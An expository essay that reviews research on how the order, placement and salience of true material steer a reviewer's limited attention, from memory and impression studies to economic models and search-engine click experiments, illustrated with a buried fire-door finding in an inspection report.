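# How order, placement and prominence steer a reviewer's limited attention

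## What it means to steer a reviewer's attention

Steering a reviewer's attention means influencing what they check by choosing the order, placement and visibility of the material's parts, while keeping every part true and present. The sender is the person, company or AI system that arranges the material. The reviewer is the person or model that must judge it, with limited time and effort that prevent them from examining everything equally. This limit is called the reviewer's attention budget. The subject draws on the psychology of memory and judgment and on the economics of attention. It also matters for AI systems, which now write many of the answers, summaries and work reports that people have to judge.

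Suppose a property company is sending a city official a report on an apartment block that lists an inspector's ten findings. Nine are routine, such as a current lift certificate, a boiler that passed and a loose handrail on the second floor. The other is serious, because the fire door at the foot of the back stairs does not open from the inside. The official has fifteen minutes for this building and eleven more files to review. One version of the report lists the door as finding 1, and another lists it as finding 9, after the handrail and the gutters. Both versions contain the same ten true sentences. An official who reads the first few findings closely and skims the rest will probably order a repair after reading the first version, but may well not after reading the second.

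### Lying, omitting, overloading, arranging

The company could keep the official from noticing the door in four ways that are easy to confuse. It could lie and write that the door opens. It could omit the finding and send the other nine. It could overload the official by scattering the ten findings through 400 pages of accurate maintenance records, too many to read in fifteen minutes in any order. Or it could send all ten findings at their natural length, with the door ninth. This report covers only the last method, arranging true material.

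The official can discover a lie by visiting the back stairs, an omission by comparing the report with the inspector's notes, and an overload by checking the page count. An arranged report passes all three checks. To see what the arrangement did, the official would need the same findings in a different order, and usually nobody has written that version.

These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. If the company moves the door to an annex that the official never opens, the effect on the official is the same as an omission, although the company can later point to the page. Volume and order also interact. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) repeats Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The more the material exceeds the reviewer's attention budget, the more its order determines what the reviewer reads.

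People can fill in what a description omits. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1946) reports reading 56 people a list of a stranger's traits without the decisive one, "warm" or "cold". Asked afterwards to choose between the two, 23 of them judged the person warm, and the portraits of those who chose "warm" and those who chose "cold" diverged much as if they had heard the word. An official who receives nine reassuring findings may likewise fill in the missing finding about the fire door. Arrangement leaves nothing out, so any effect it has must arise in another way.

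"Steering" here means the effect on the reviewer's attention, whether or not anyone intended it. Every report has some order, and an inspector who works floor by floor might list the door ninth without considering how that would affect the official.

### Whether the reviewer looks at all

An arrangement can affect whether the official looks at finding 9, what the official thinks of it after reading it, and whether the official remembers it when deciding. We can often infer little about one of these effects from evidence about another. For example, an official who keeps the report open while deciding doesn't need to remember its findings, but may still have skipped a page.

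Loewenstein and Wojtowicz define attention as the selective allocation of a scarce mental resource to some tasks at the expense of others. They criticize the older picture of attention as a bottleneck, because everything in a bottle eventually gets through the neck, whereas most of the information that reaches a person is lost. A reviewer who skims past a finding may therefore never take it in.

They sort the mechanisms that direct attention into bottom-up, top-down and motivational ones, and a sender can influence each to some extent. Bottom-up attention responds automatically to an object's own properties, such as the color of a red box or the size of a large heading. Top-down attention follows the reader's goals, memories and beliefs. For example, an official with a list of fire exits to check will find the door wherever the company has put it. The motivational mechanisms are feelings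 such as boredom and curiosity. A sender can bore the reader with eight dull findings in a row before presenting the ninth.

People can manage limited attention well when they know what matters. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman that Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe, participants worked on two tasks at once and earned money for either one only if they did the primary task perfectly. They gave the primary task all the attention it needed and used whatever was left on the other. The official has a harder task because nobody has marked which finding most needs attention, and the easiest clue to a finding's importance is where the sender placed it.

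Prominence is how visible the sender has made an item, through its position, size, colour, heading level or the number of clicks it takes to reach it. Salience is how strongly an item draws attention because it contrasts with its surroundings. A position effect is a change in how often people read, notice or choose an item that is caused by its place in the sequence alone. The classic laboratory studies of order provide almost no evidence about position effects that arise from skipping, because the experimenter presented every item and participants could not skip any. Records of behaviour, such as clicks on search results, provide better evidence about skipping.

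### What the reviewer remembers

The best-known order effect is in memory. In 1962 the psychologist Bennet Murdock gave students lists of words, one word at a time, and asked them to write down as many as they could in any order. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* gives the number of participants as 103. The chance of recall, plotted against a word's place in the list, forms the serial position curve, which is high at both ends and lower in the middle. The advantage of the first items is called the primacy effect, and that of the last items is called the recency effect.

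The two ends of the curve have different causes. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, participants repeated words aloud as they studied so that their rehearsal, usually silent, could be recorded. They repeated words from the start of the list more than the rest, and recall rose with the number of repetitions. They remembered the final words well because they were still rehearsing them when the test began. In the 1966 experiment described on the Simply Psychology page, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz made people count for thirty seconds before recalling the words. This eliminated the advantage of the last words but not that of the first.

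The curve suggests that ninth of ten is an awkward place for the company to put the fire door, because an official who reads the whole report and decides at once would remember it fairly well. Judging by memory alone, a sender who wanted the door forgotten would do better to put it fifth or sixth. If the official decides next week, they would remember the ninth item little better than the sixth. The comparison is loose, because a word list has no headings, the students could not look back, and an official who can reopen the file hardly depends on recall.

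### How the first items colour the later ones

Asch's main experiment on order tested how people judge a person from a list of traits. He read six traits aloud, about five seconds apart, and then repeated the list. One group of 34 students heard a person described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. A second group of 24 heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described a "problem" whose difficulties held back his abilities. Students also interpreted the middle traits differently, seeing "critical" or "impulsive" as a merit when the list began with "intelligent" and as a fault when it began with "envious".

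Asch then read both orders to 24 new students, the unfavourable one first. Fourteen said their impression had changed with the order. Ten said it had not, and some of them explained that they had waited for the end of the list before making up their minds. In a further experiment, he put one dubious trait, "evasive", at the end or the beginning of an otherwise favourable list, and the results were less clear. When it came last, some people played it down or left it out, while others changed their whole impression because of it. A single serious problem at the end of a good report is much like "evasive" at the end of that list. The reader may play it down or may let it change their view of the whole report, and Asch's results give no firm basis for predicting which.

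His explanation was that the first words set a direction and later words take their meaning from it. To test how much surrounding words can change a word's meaning, he asked two groups for synonyms of "calm", which followed "kind, wise, honest" for one group and "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous" for the other. The first group gave gentler synonyms and the second gave grimmer ones. In another variation, he presented the first three traits of the favourable list as one person and the last three as another, then revealed that both lists described a single person. Of 52 students, 32 had trouble combining them, mostly because the two halves seemed to contradict each other. Among 24 who had heard all six traits as one description, nine reported difficulty, and only two of those nine mentioned contradiction. If this carries over to reports, a problem will seem less at odds with a favourable account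 when the sender includes it in that account than when it has its own heading.

It is safer to assume that the order effect in the 1946 study is small. The subjects were students, mostly beginners in psychology, who judged an imaginary stranger from a handful of adjectives. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of attempts to replicate the work, lists one study that supports a small primacy effect in impressions of people. The clear failure to replicate in that record, by Nauts and colleagues in 2014, concerns the special importance of warmth, not the order experiment.

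A rival explanation is attention decrement, in which people attend less and less as they move through a sequence, so later items count for less, whatever they mean. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) offers good evidence for it. Participants saw a series of numbers and estimated the average at the end, and the early numbers weighed more heavily in their estimates. Fading attention explains this result easily. Asch's account does not, because a number's meaning doesn't change with the numbers before it. In related experiments, the primacy effect gave way to a recency effect when people had to respond to each item, recall it or say it aloud. Those demands keep attention up to the end of the list. They were an early but imperfect remedy, since they shifted the extra weight to the later items.

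### When the last item weighs more

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to bring the conflicting results under one rule in their belief-adjustment model of 1992. The reviewer holds a current belief, say the probability that the building is safe, and treats it as an anchor. Each new item moves the belief up or down from there, and the result becomes the anchor for the next item. With belief S between 0 and 1, and with each item x scored s(x) from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour), the step is

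Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ · s(xₖ)

The weight w depends on the anchor, Sₖ₋₁. It is proportional to Sₖ₋₁ for an unfavourable item and to 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for a favourable one. The more an item contradicts the reviewer's current opinion of the building, the more it changes that opinion. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

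Suppose the starting belief is 0.5, the proportionality constants are 1, and there is one favourable item of +0.4 and one unfavourable item of −0.4. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and then falls by 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.42. If the unfavourable item comes first, the belief falls to 0.3 and then rises by 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.58. The later item has more influence in both cases. Two favourable items, of +0.4 and +0.2, lead to 0.76 in either order. So the model predicts a recency effect for mixed evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way.

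That prediction holds only when the reviewer revises the belief after each item. When people give one answer at the end of a short, simple series, Hogarth and Einhorn expect them to anchor on the beginning and make a single adjustment for the rest, which favours the first items. When the items are complex, people return to revising step by step, even if nobody asks them to. In long series the model again predicts primacy, because people tire and adjust less for each new item, which is the same as attention decrement. Length seems to matter in later data too. In *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, participants judged whether a medicine worsened a side effect while the strength of the link changed. The order of the evidence affected four of five summary measures in a long version of the task, and none in a short one.

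Tests have mostly supported the recency prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when items of evidence conflicted, and more of it when the items differed more in value. Participants still showed some recency after training meant to help them understand the task, which suggests that a warning about order may not be enough. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors, who gather evidence piece by piece and revise their view as they go. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which concerns people who work with AI systems, cites a newer finding by Schreiner and colleagues that people often put disproportionate weight on the latest outcome.

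Recency in judgment does not seem to come only from forgetting the early evidence. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, tested this with 80 children aged about six and nine. In one version of the task, a child turned over four cards that showed whether a story character had been nice or naughty in a given month, and judged how good the character had been all year. Children who gave a new judgment after every card showed strong recency. When the same children saw the sequences again and judged only at the end, the recency disappeared, although forgetting should have produced it both times. Schlottmann notes that in adults, too, what people recall is often independent of what they conclude. An early conclusion can also influence a later one. In an experiment described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, students played jurors, and the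 tentative verdict they gave partway through influenced their final one.

Listing the faulty fire door ninth is therefore a gamble for the company. It helps if the official stops at finding 4. It may backfire if the official reads to the end and scores each finding in turn, because the official will by then have a high opinion of the building, and the door will do the most damage it can to that opinion.

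### Contrast with the surroundings

Position is only part of what makes an item count. The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer have built a theory of choice around salience, first for gambles (2012) and then for consumer goods (2013). In the consumer version, a buyer compares goods that differ in quality q and price p. Each attribute of each good draws attention according to its distance from the average across the goods on offer. A standard form of the salience function, for positive values, is

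σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the good's own value and ā the average. Salience rises as a moves away from the average. It falls if the same amount is added to both, so a gap of 10 between small numbers stands out more than a gap of 10 between large ones.

The buyer then gives too little weight to the less salient attribute. Apart from a scaling constant, the buyer values a good of quality q and price p at q − δp if quality is more salient, and at δq − p if price is. The number δ lies between 0 and 1, and when δ = 1 there is no distortion.

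A shop sells two bottles of wine whose prices differ by 10. A restaurant charges 30 more than the shop for each bottle, so the difference there is also 10. Quality is measured in units of money, and δ = 0.5.

| Place | Wine | Quality | Price | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Better | 60 | 20 | 0.067 | 0.143 | 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10 |
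| Shop | Plainer | 45 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.200 | 0.5 × 45 − 10 = 12.5 |
| Restaurant | Better | 60 | 50 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 60 − 0.5 × 50 = 35 |
| Restaurant | Plainer | 45 | 40 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 45 − 0.5 × 40 = 25 |

In the shop, the prices stand out and the buyer takes the plainer wine. In the restaurant, the same price gap of 10 looks small beside prices of 40 and 50, so quality stands out and the buyer takes the better wine. Without the distortion, the buyer would prefer the better wine by a margin of 5 in both places.

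The same function shows how a sender could weaken a finding without moving it. If the ten findings are scored for severity from 0 to 10, with the fire door at 9 and the report's average at 2, the door's salience is 7/11, or about 0.64. If the company words the routine findings as grave warnings, so that the average rises to 7, the door's salience drops to 2/16, or about 0.13, even though its own position and wording haven't changed. This example extends the theory beyond the purchases and gambles it was built for. Because the theory assumes that the buyer sees every price and every quality, it describes how an item weighs in a judgment once the reviewer has read it, and doesn't cover the official who gave up at finding 4.

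## A model of a sender who chooses the order

A small calculation shows how much the property company could gain by choosing where to put the fire door. It is an illustration only, and its numbers come from no experiment. The report has ten findings, and exactly one of them, the door, is a serious problem. If the official reads that finding first, the chance that they spot the problem is 60%. Each later place in the reading order cuts the chance by 16% of its previous value, because the official tires and starts to skim. The chance of spotting a problem in place k is then

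d(k) = 0.6 × 0.84ᵏ⁻¹

This gives 60% in first place, about 50% in second, 30% in fifth and 12% in tenth. If someone shuffles the findings before the official reads them, the door finding is equally likely to land in any of the ten places, and the average is about 31%.

### When the sender's order deserves trust

Suppose an honest company puts the door first and a dishonest one puts it last. The official doesn't know which kind of company wrote the report, and can either read it in the order given or shuffle it. Let h be the probability that the company is honest. Reading in the given order is better when

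0.60h + 0.125(1 − h) > 0.309

which means when h is above about 0.39. The threshold is below one half because an honest order gains the official 29 percentage points over shuffling, while a dishonest order costs only 18. An official who thinks the company slightly more likely to be dishonest than honest should still read the report as it stands, if these are the only two choices.

If a company lists its findings floor by floor, without thinking about their severity, the door could be anywhere in the list, so the official does equally well with or without a shuffle. Such companies don't affect this comparison, so the 39% applies to companies that choose the order with the official in mind.

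### Why both sides end up randomizing

An official who suspects dishonesty might start from the end. The official then reads the tenth item, the door, while still fresh, and finds it 60% of the time. Once the company learns this, it moves the door to the top of the list, which the official now reads last. The official goes back to reading from the top, and the company moves the door again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side can always do better by switching.

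Tossing a coin to choose the reading direction helps the official, but the company can still hide the door in the middle. A door in fifth or sixth place gets middling attention from either end, and the official finds it only 27% of the time. If the official reads in a fully random order, the chance is 31% wherever the company puts the door. The company can likewise hold the chance to 31% by placing the door at random, whatever reading order the official chooses. Neither side can guarantee itself a better result than 31% against an opponent who knows its method.

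| How the official reads | Door in first place | Door where this rule is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| In the company's order | 60% | 12% (tenth) |
| From the end | 12% | 12% (first) |
| From either end, by coin toss | 36% | 27% (fifth or sixth) |
| Fully shuffled | 31% | 31% (anywhere) |
| First finding first, the rest shuffled | 60% | 28% (anywhere but first) |

The rule in the last row is better than simple trust because it does just as well with an honest company and more than twice as well with a dishonest one. It also does better than a full shuffle whenever the chance of honesty is above 10%. An honest company has already put the door first, so only a dishonest one benefits from choosing the order of the other nine findings. This assumes there is only one problem. If there were three, an honest company would put them in the first three places, and shuffling everything after the first would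 lose some of the useful information in that order.

Random checks can also deter the company from hiding the door. Suppose it gains an amount G whenever the official misses the door, and pays a fine whenever the official finds the door anywhere but at the top. If the official reads in the given order, the fine has to exceed 3.8 times G before the company does better by listing the door first. If the official reads the first finding and shuffles the rest, a fine of about 1.2 times G is enough, and the official then finds the door 60% of the time because the company lists it first. The official has to keep shuffling after companies become honest, or they will again gain by hiding serious findings. Someone also has to show that the company knew how serious the door was, which is difficult when it can say that it listed the findings by floor.

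Shuffling has drawbacks that the example leaves out. Ten separate findings can be read in any order, but a legal argument or a set of code changes may make little sense in a random one. Shuffling also doesn't prevent a sender from hiding a finding among many others. If the company adds ten more true and trivial findings, the chance of spotting the door in a shuffled report falls from 31% to 18%.

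### A reader who decides where to look next

In the ten-item example, the reader's pattern of attention is fixed in advance. Real readers decide what to attend to as they go, so a reader whom the sender pushes towards one item might compensate by neglecting it later. Gossner, Steiner and Stewart (2020) show in *Attention Please!* that, under fairly general conditions, this later neglect can't cancel the push.

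The reader in this model can be pictured as a shopper comparing several products of unknown quality. In each period, the shopper looks at one product and gets a noisy signal about it, which raises or lowers their opinion of that product and leaves their opinion of the others unchanged. The shopper buys the product and stops if that opinion reaches an upper threshold, and rejects the product if it falls to a lower one. A shopper who has rejected every product buys nothing, which is an outside option of known value.

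In the simplest version, each product is either good or bad, and each signal is correct with probability λ, which is greater than one half. The opinion of a product is the log-likelihood ratio

p = log(λ / (1 − λ)) × (favourable signals − unfavourable signals)

The sender can only make the shopper look at a target product more often than they otherwise would, perhaps just once at the start. This never lowers the chance that the shopper buys the target or raises the chance that they buy anything else, even if the target is worse than every other product.

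Gossner and colleagues explain the proof with decks of cards. Each product has a face-down deck, with one signal on each card. The shopper chooses which deck to draw from, but can't change the order of the cards within it. That order determines in advance whether a deck would take the shopper to the upper threshold first, which leads to acceptance, or to the lower one, which leads to rejection. If every deck leads to rejection, the shopper buys nothing, and if exactly one leads to acceptance, the shopper buys that product, whatever order they draw from the decks in. The sender can influence the purchase only when two or more decks lead to acceptance, because the shopper buys whichever product reaches the upper threshold first.

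Suppose, for illustration, that each signal is correct 70% of the time and the shopper reaches a verdict when one kind of signal outnumbers the other by two. A shopper who examines a bad product until reaching a verdict accepts it about 16% of the time, through a lucky run of signals. If the shelf holds one good and one bad product, the shopper goes home with the bad one about 2% of the time when examining the good one first, compared with 16% when examining the bad one first. In either order, the shopper leaves with nothing 13% of the time.

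With two products, the shopper can never overcompensate for the push. If a steered shopper and an unsteered one face the same decks, the steered one starts ahead on the target's deck. If the unsteered one ever catches up, both have seen the same cards, so they hold the same opinions and behave identically from then on.

With three or more products, two shoppers who are level on the target's deck may not have seen the same cards from the other decks, so the proof needs two further assumptions. The shopper's next look must depend only on their current opinions, not on how much time has passed. And when the shopper isn't looking at the target, how they divide their attention among the other products must not depend on what they think of the target. The paper also assumes that shoppers don't go back to products they have rejected. Without the assumption about dividing attention, steering can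 backfire. Gossner and colleagues construct a shopper who normally glances at product 2 and then studies product 1 until reaching a verdict. If a seller makes this shopper look at product 1 first, the shopper studies product 3 next, and their chance of buying product 1 drops from one half to at most one quarter.

These assumptions are less restrictive than they look, because a shopper who picks the best sequence of looks, given fixed thresholds, will satisfy them. It is partly an open question whether the result holds when the shopper also picks the best moment to stop.

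### When the reader has to choose something

Without an outside option, the shopper must buy one of the products. They can then end up with a product they have barely examined because they rejected the others. Drawing attention to a bad product can make the shopper less likely to choose it, since they find out sooner that it is bad. Gossner and colleagues show that, as the evidence becomes very precise, extra attention raises the chance of choosing a good product and lowers the chance of choosing a bad one. They note a similar pattern in laboratory experiments with forced choices, where longer looks make people more likely to choose attractive items and less likely to choose unpleasant ones.

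The difference comes from when the shopper stops looking. If a shopper had no outside option but still examined products until accepting one or rejecting them all, and picked at random after rejecting them all, steering would work just as before. An outside option also doesn't always guarantee the result. An earlier draft of *Attention Please!* (Gossner, Steiner and Stewart, 2019) points out that a shopper may already be confident that two products are both worth buying. The shopper is then very unlikely to walk away, so the choice is in effect forced.

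### From choosing products to finding defects

The official is looking for a problem, so flagging a finding corresponds to buying a product, and passing the report without flagging anything is the outside option. The basic model fits an official who needs just one reason to send the report back. If the company draws the official's attention towards the loose handrail, the official becomes more likely to flag it and less likely to flag the fire door.

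However, the order doesn't change the chance that the official flags nothing, because an official with unlimited patience will examine every finding before passing the report. The company can still use the order to replace a serious objection with a trivial one. Its large advantage in the ten-item example came entirely from the official's limited attention budget.

Gossner and colleagues' variant for clinical trials comes closer to describing a reviewer with such a budget. A laboratory tests several drugs on a fixed number of patients, drops those that score badly and approves those that score well, possibly more than one. Giving a target drug to more patients raises its chance of approval and lowers every other drug's chance. If we replace patients with looks and approved drugs with flagged findings, the order can now produce a clean pass, because the official may run out of looks before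 reaching a verdict on the door.

The same reasoning suggests that a company trying to exhaust the official would open with harmless but ambiguous findings, since the official could dismiss obviously trivial ones at once. Suppose each look at a finding gives a signal that is correct 70% of the time, and the official decides once the signals for one verdict outnumber those for the other by two. Settling a finding then takes about 3.4 looks on average. If the finding is so vague that each signal is correct only 55% of the time, the official needs a lead of eight to be about as sure, which takes about 53 looks. This extends the model, and nobody appears to have tested it on reviewers.

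The forced-choice result suggests a possible remedy. If the official must name the most serious of the ten findings and has enough time to examine them properly, drawing attention to the handrail helps the official rule it out. If a city asked for the worst finding in every report, some of the company's distractions would help the official, though again only in theory.

The model fits the official badly in two ways. It assumes that each look gives information about only one item, but a jammed fire door may well suggest poor maintenance elsewhere. It also assumes that the reader infers nothing from being steered. Gossner and colleagues cite an experiment by Atalay and colleagues that supports this for shoppers, who chose a product more often when it was in the centre of a display but didn't infer that its brand was better. An official who knows that the company wants to pass the inspection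 has more reason than a shopper to ask why the handrail comes first.

### What extra attention takes from the rest

These models assume that attention to one item comes at the expense of others. The economist John Conlon measured this directly in an online experiment, reported in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (2025). The 590 participants each made 80 choices between two ways of earning a bonus. Option A paid a stated sum, about 40 cents on average, plus a small chance of winning a dollar or two. Option B paid the combined value of three coloured boxes and some pennies, nickels and dimes. Each box was worth 0, 10 or 20 cents, depending on how much the participant had said they liked its colour.

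An attentive participant should respond equally to ten more cents in coins and ten more cents in boxes, so Conlon could measure attention by how strongly each part of an option affected choices. By this measure, participants gave the coins more than twice as much attention as the boxes, and gave the stated sum in option A even more. They largely ignored the lottery, which was the only part missing from the decision screen. Ignorance of the values doesn't explain these differences, because 74% of participants correctly gave the value of every coin and every colour afterwards, and the pattern among them was much the same.

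After the first 20 choices, most participants began to see a message about one randomly chosen part of option B, such as a reminder that 12 pennies add 12 cents. Conlon had told them that the choice of message was random, and they had to show that they understood this before continuing. The message still made them respond more to the part it described. An extra ten cents in one part of option B raised the chance of choosing B by 7.4 percentage points without a message about that part, and by 12.5 points, or 69% more, with one.

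Attention to everything else fell by about 10%. In total, this loss was about 75% of the gain, and the change in overall attention was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is consistent with people having a roughly fixed amount of attention. This shift in attention was also enough to distort what people appeared to want. Judging only by their choices, an observer would have concluded that they valued the boxes 147% as much as the coins when the message described a box, and 31% as much when it described a coin.

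The messages also made option B more popular, by about 2 percentage points, although most participants already knew everything in them. Conlon concludes that people treat a part they overlook as if it were worth nothing, instead of assuming its average value. If officials do the same, they will count a finding they skimmed as harmless, when it would be safer to assume it is as risky as a typical one.

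In the last 20 choices, some participants saw a message about the lottery. They had guessed, on average, that the chance of winning was 27%, but it was about 10%. A message that gave the true odds raised the share choosing option A by 5.1 percentage points, even though it was bad news about option A. A similar message without the odds raised the share by 9.1 points. The bad news made the lottery less appealing, but the reminder that there was a lottery had a larger effect.

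Putting the fire door in the headline is risky for a company. A door that doesn't open is purely a fault, so attention to it should count against the building. This differs from a poor lottery ticket, which is still worth something, so attention to it helps the option it belongs to.

A message continued to affect attention after it disappeared from the screen, but only until a message about a different part replaced it. Attention to the original part then fell to about what it would have been without a message. This suggests that in a report with a highlighted box on every page, the latest box may cancel the effect of the earlier ones. However, Conlon's participants read short reminders and made choices worth cents. He varied the messages, not the order of a long document, and he inferred attention from choices without tracking where people looked.

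Only seven participants mentioned the messages when he asked them how they had chosen. Reviewers may therefore be poor witnesses to what steered them.

### A well-meaning sender may hold something back

So far the sender's interests have mostly been opposed to the reviewer's, but a sender who wants the reviewer to decide well may also have reason to redirect attention. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a sender and a reader who must make an effort to process information. Both want a good decision, but only the reader counts that effort. If the decision involves a single issue, the sender should always provide full information, but if it involves several, withholding information on one issue can sometimes improve the decision by getting the reader to attend to another.

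A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the number of issues matters. The official has the energy to study only one issue, the boiler or the wiring. Understanding the boiler improves the decision by 5 and takes effort worth 1, for a net gain of 4. Understanding the wiring improves the decision by 8 but takes effort worth 5, for a net gain of 3. Given pages on both, the official studies the boiler. If a well-meaning inspector leaves out the boiler pages, the official studies the wiring, and the decision improves by 8 instead of 5. If the boiler were the only issue, the official would learn nothing without those pages.

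By the official's own measure, the inspector has made things worse, because the net gain has fallen from 4 to 3. The model justifies withholding information only if the quality of the decision matters more than the reader's time, which is plausible for fire safety but less so for a restaurant menu. The sender must also know which issue is which. In a second paper, on how best to withhold information, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) connect the problem to Herbert Simon's call for systems that filter information intelligently.

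A reviewer has good reason to resent a sender who withholds information, even if the sender is a friend. In the example, the inspector could get the same benefit by putting the wiring first and the boiler in an appendix, provided that the official reads in order and stops when tired. This is gentler than withholding, because an official who disagrees can still turn to the appendix. A report can therefore steer attention strongly and still serve the reviewer well.

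In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) study a sender whose reader chooses how much attention to give. They find that the sender will exaggerate even when the two share the same goals. An inspector who fears that the official will skim has a reason to call every fault urgent, and an official who knows this will discount the word. Both would be better off if the inspector could commit in advance to a rule for using it. Bloedel and Segal also conclude that a sender who shares the reader's goals manipulates attention because the reader has several things to attend to, which is close to the result on single and multiple issues. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* illustrates their theory with an online retailer, whose choice of what to display affects how long shoppers look at a page and in what order they scan it.

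### What the order reveals about the sender

An official who knows the company's motives can treat the order itself as evidence. Return to the ten findings, and suppose the official thinks the company is as likely to be honest as dishonest. The official reads the first finding and sees nothing serious. If the company is honest, that finding is the door, and the official had a 40% chance of missing it. If the company is dishonest, the first finding is routine and the official was certain to see nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the company is honest is now

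(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The official should therefore spend most of the remaining effort on the other nine findings. The inference is weaker if some buildings have no serious problem, because an honest company's report on such a building would also open with something routine. If only half of all reports contain a serious problem, the probability that the company is honest falls from 50% to 41%.

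A dishonest company can anticipate this reasoning too. If it puts the loose handrail first, the official can't tell from the first page whether the company is hiding something worse or has honestly listed its findings from worst to mildest for a building with little wrong. An official who knows the company's motives has reason to distrust the order, but if the company varies where it hides serious problems, the official won't know where to look instead.

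Knowing about the steering might not protect people from it either. In *Attention, Information, and Persuasion*, an earlier version of his paper, Conlon (2024) suggests that eye-catching messages may redirect attention even when people recognize them as manipulative. His evidence is indirect, because his participants knew the messages were random and had no reason to suspect anyone of trying to mislead them.

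The official can learn more from the order if the company has to follow a stated rule. A rule that findings go floor by floor is easy to check, and it prevents the company from choosing where the door appears. But it helps the official no more than a shuffle would, because the door may be on any floor. A rule that the most serious finding goes first would raise the official's chance from 31% to 60%, but to confirm that the company obeyed it, the official has to examine the findings further down. Checking a few of those at random takes less work than reading them all, and it gives the company a reason to follow the rule.

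## Search results and lists of papers

People click the top results of a web search far more than the lower ones. This alone doesn't show that position matters, because search engines try to put the best results first. Someone who read all ten results with equal care and clicked the best one would also click mostly at the top. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, point out that the average click rate at a given rank reflects both the effect of the rank and the typical quality of the pages there. Similarly, if officials act on the first finding in an inspection report more often than on the ninth, the reason may be that inspectors tend to list serious findings first.

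Researchers can separate the effect of position from that of quality by showing people the same item in different places, or by finding a list whose order is unrelated to quality.

### Swapping and reversing Google's results

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked 34 students at Cornell University to answer ten questions with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and recorded usable eye movements from 29 of them. The students generally read from top to bottom. They looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first much more. They paid much less attention to results below the sixth or so, which they usually had to scroll to see. When they clicked the top result, they had already looked at the second 57% of the time, the third 30% and the sixth only 4%.

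The team then recruited 22 more students and split them into three groups. One group saw Google's real order, another saw the first two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. None of the students said afterwards that they had suspected anything. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. The table combines the real and swapped orders and shows the number of searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

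| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First result more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second result more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Students chose the first result more often even when the second was better. If position made no difference, the bottom row would be roughly the reverse of the top one. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias", because the students seemed to trust Google to rank pages well. Such trust can be reasonable, since a search engine has more information about a page than its short description shows. Some of the preference may also be because many students clicked the first result without looking at the second. The numbers are small, and each student contributed several searches.

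Students who saw the reversed page looked at more results, and the average rank of the results they clicked moved down the page from 2.66 to 4.03. So they noticed that the top results were poor, even though they didn't suspect that anyone had moved them. But they clicked less often overall, and when they clicked near the top they settled for less relevant pages. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), by largely the same team, reports that this extra scrutiny didn't bring the students' success rate back to normal. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) likewise found that people spent longer searching and succeeded less often when the page they needed was low on the list. Success dropped more when they were looking for a piece of information than for a particular website.

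A German replication shows most clearly how moving a single result affects its clicks. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski gave 25 students ten search tasks in 2016, with the same three orders. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom of the page. In the normal order, nobody chose any of the last five results, but when the order was reversed and those five came first, each received up to 10% of the clicks.

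Unlike the American team, Schultheiß and colleagues concluded that relevance affected clicks more than position did, although position had more effect on where the students looked. They suggest that their participants, many of whom studied library and information science, may have been unusually good at searching. The students also rated each result's relevance after finishing the task, so some may have given higher ratings to pages they had already chosen. They spent an average of 38 seconds reading the reversed page, compared with 17 for the normal one. A reader with enough time and a clear question can partly make up for a bad order, but the official has only fifteen minutes and no particular fault in mind.

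### The cascade model

These experiments leave open why clicks fall with rank. Perhaps readers pay less attention to each successive result whatever it contains, or perhaps they stop when they find something good enough. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, compared four explanations by altering the rankings of a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. The cascade model, in which people read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result, best explained clicks at the early ranks. Models in which attention decays steadily, or in which some users click the first result indiscriminately, did not explain the data well.

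In this model, each result i has a probability rᵢ that a person who looks at it will click it. The person only reaches result i after passing over every result above it, so the probability of a click there is

P(Cᵢ = 1) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose searchers read down a list of results and stop at the first one they click, and 40% of those who see a certain page's listing click it. In first place, the page gets clicks from 40% of searchers. In third place, below two poor results that each attract 10% of those who see them, it gets 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32%. If the two results above it each attract 60% instead, it gets only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, which is about a fifth as many clicks for the same position.

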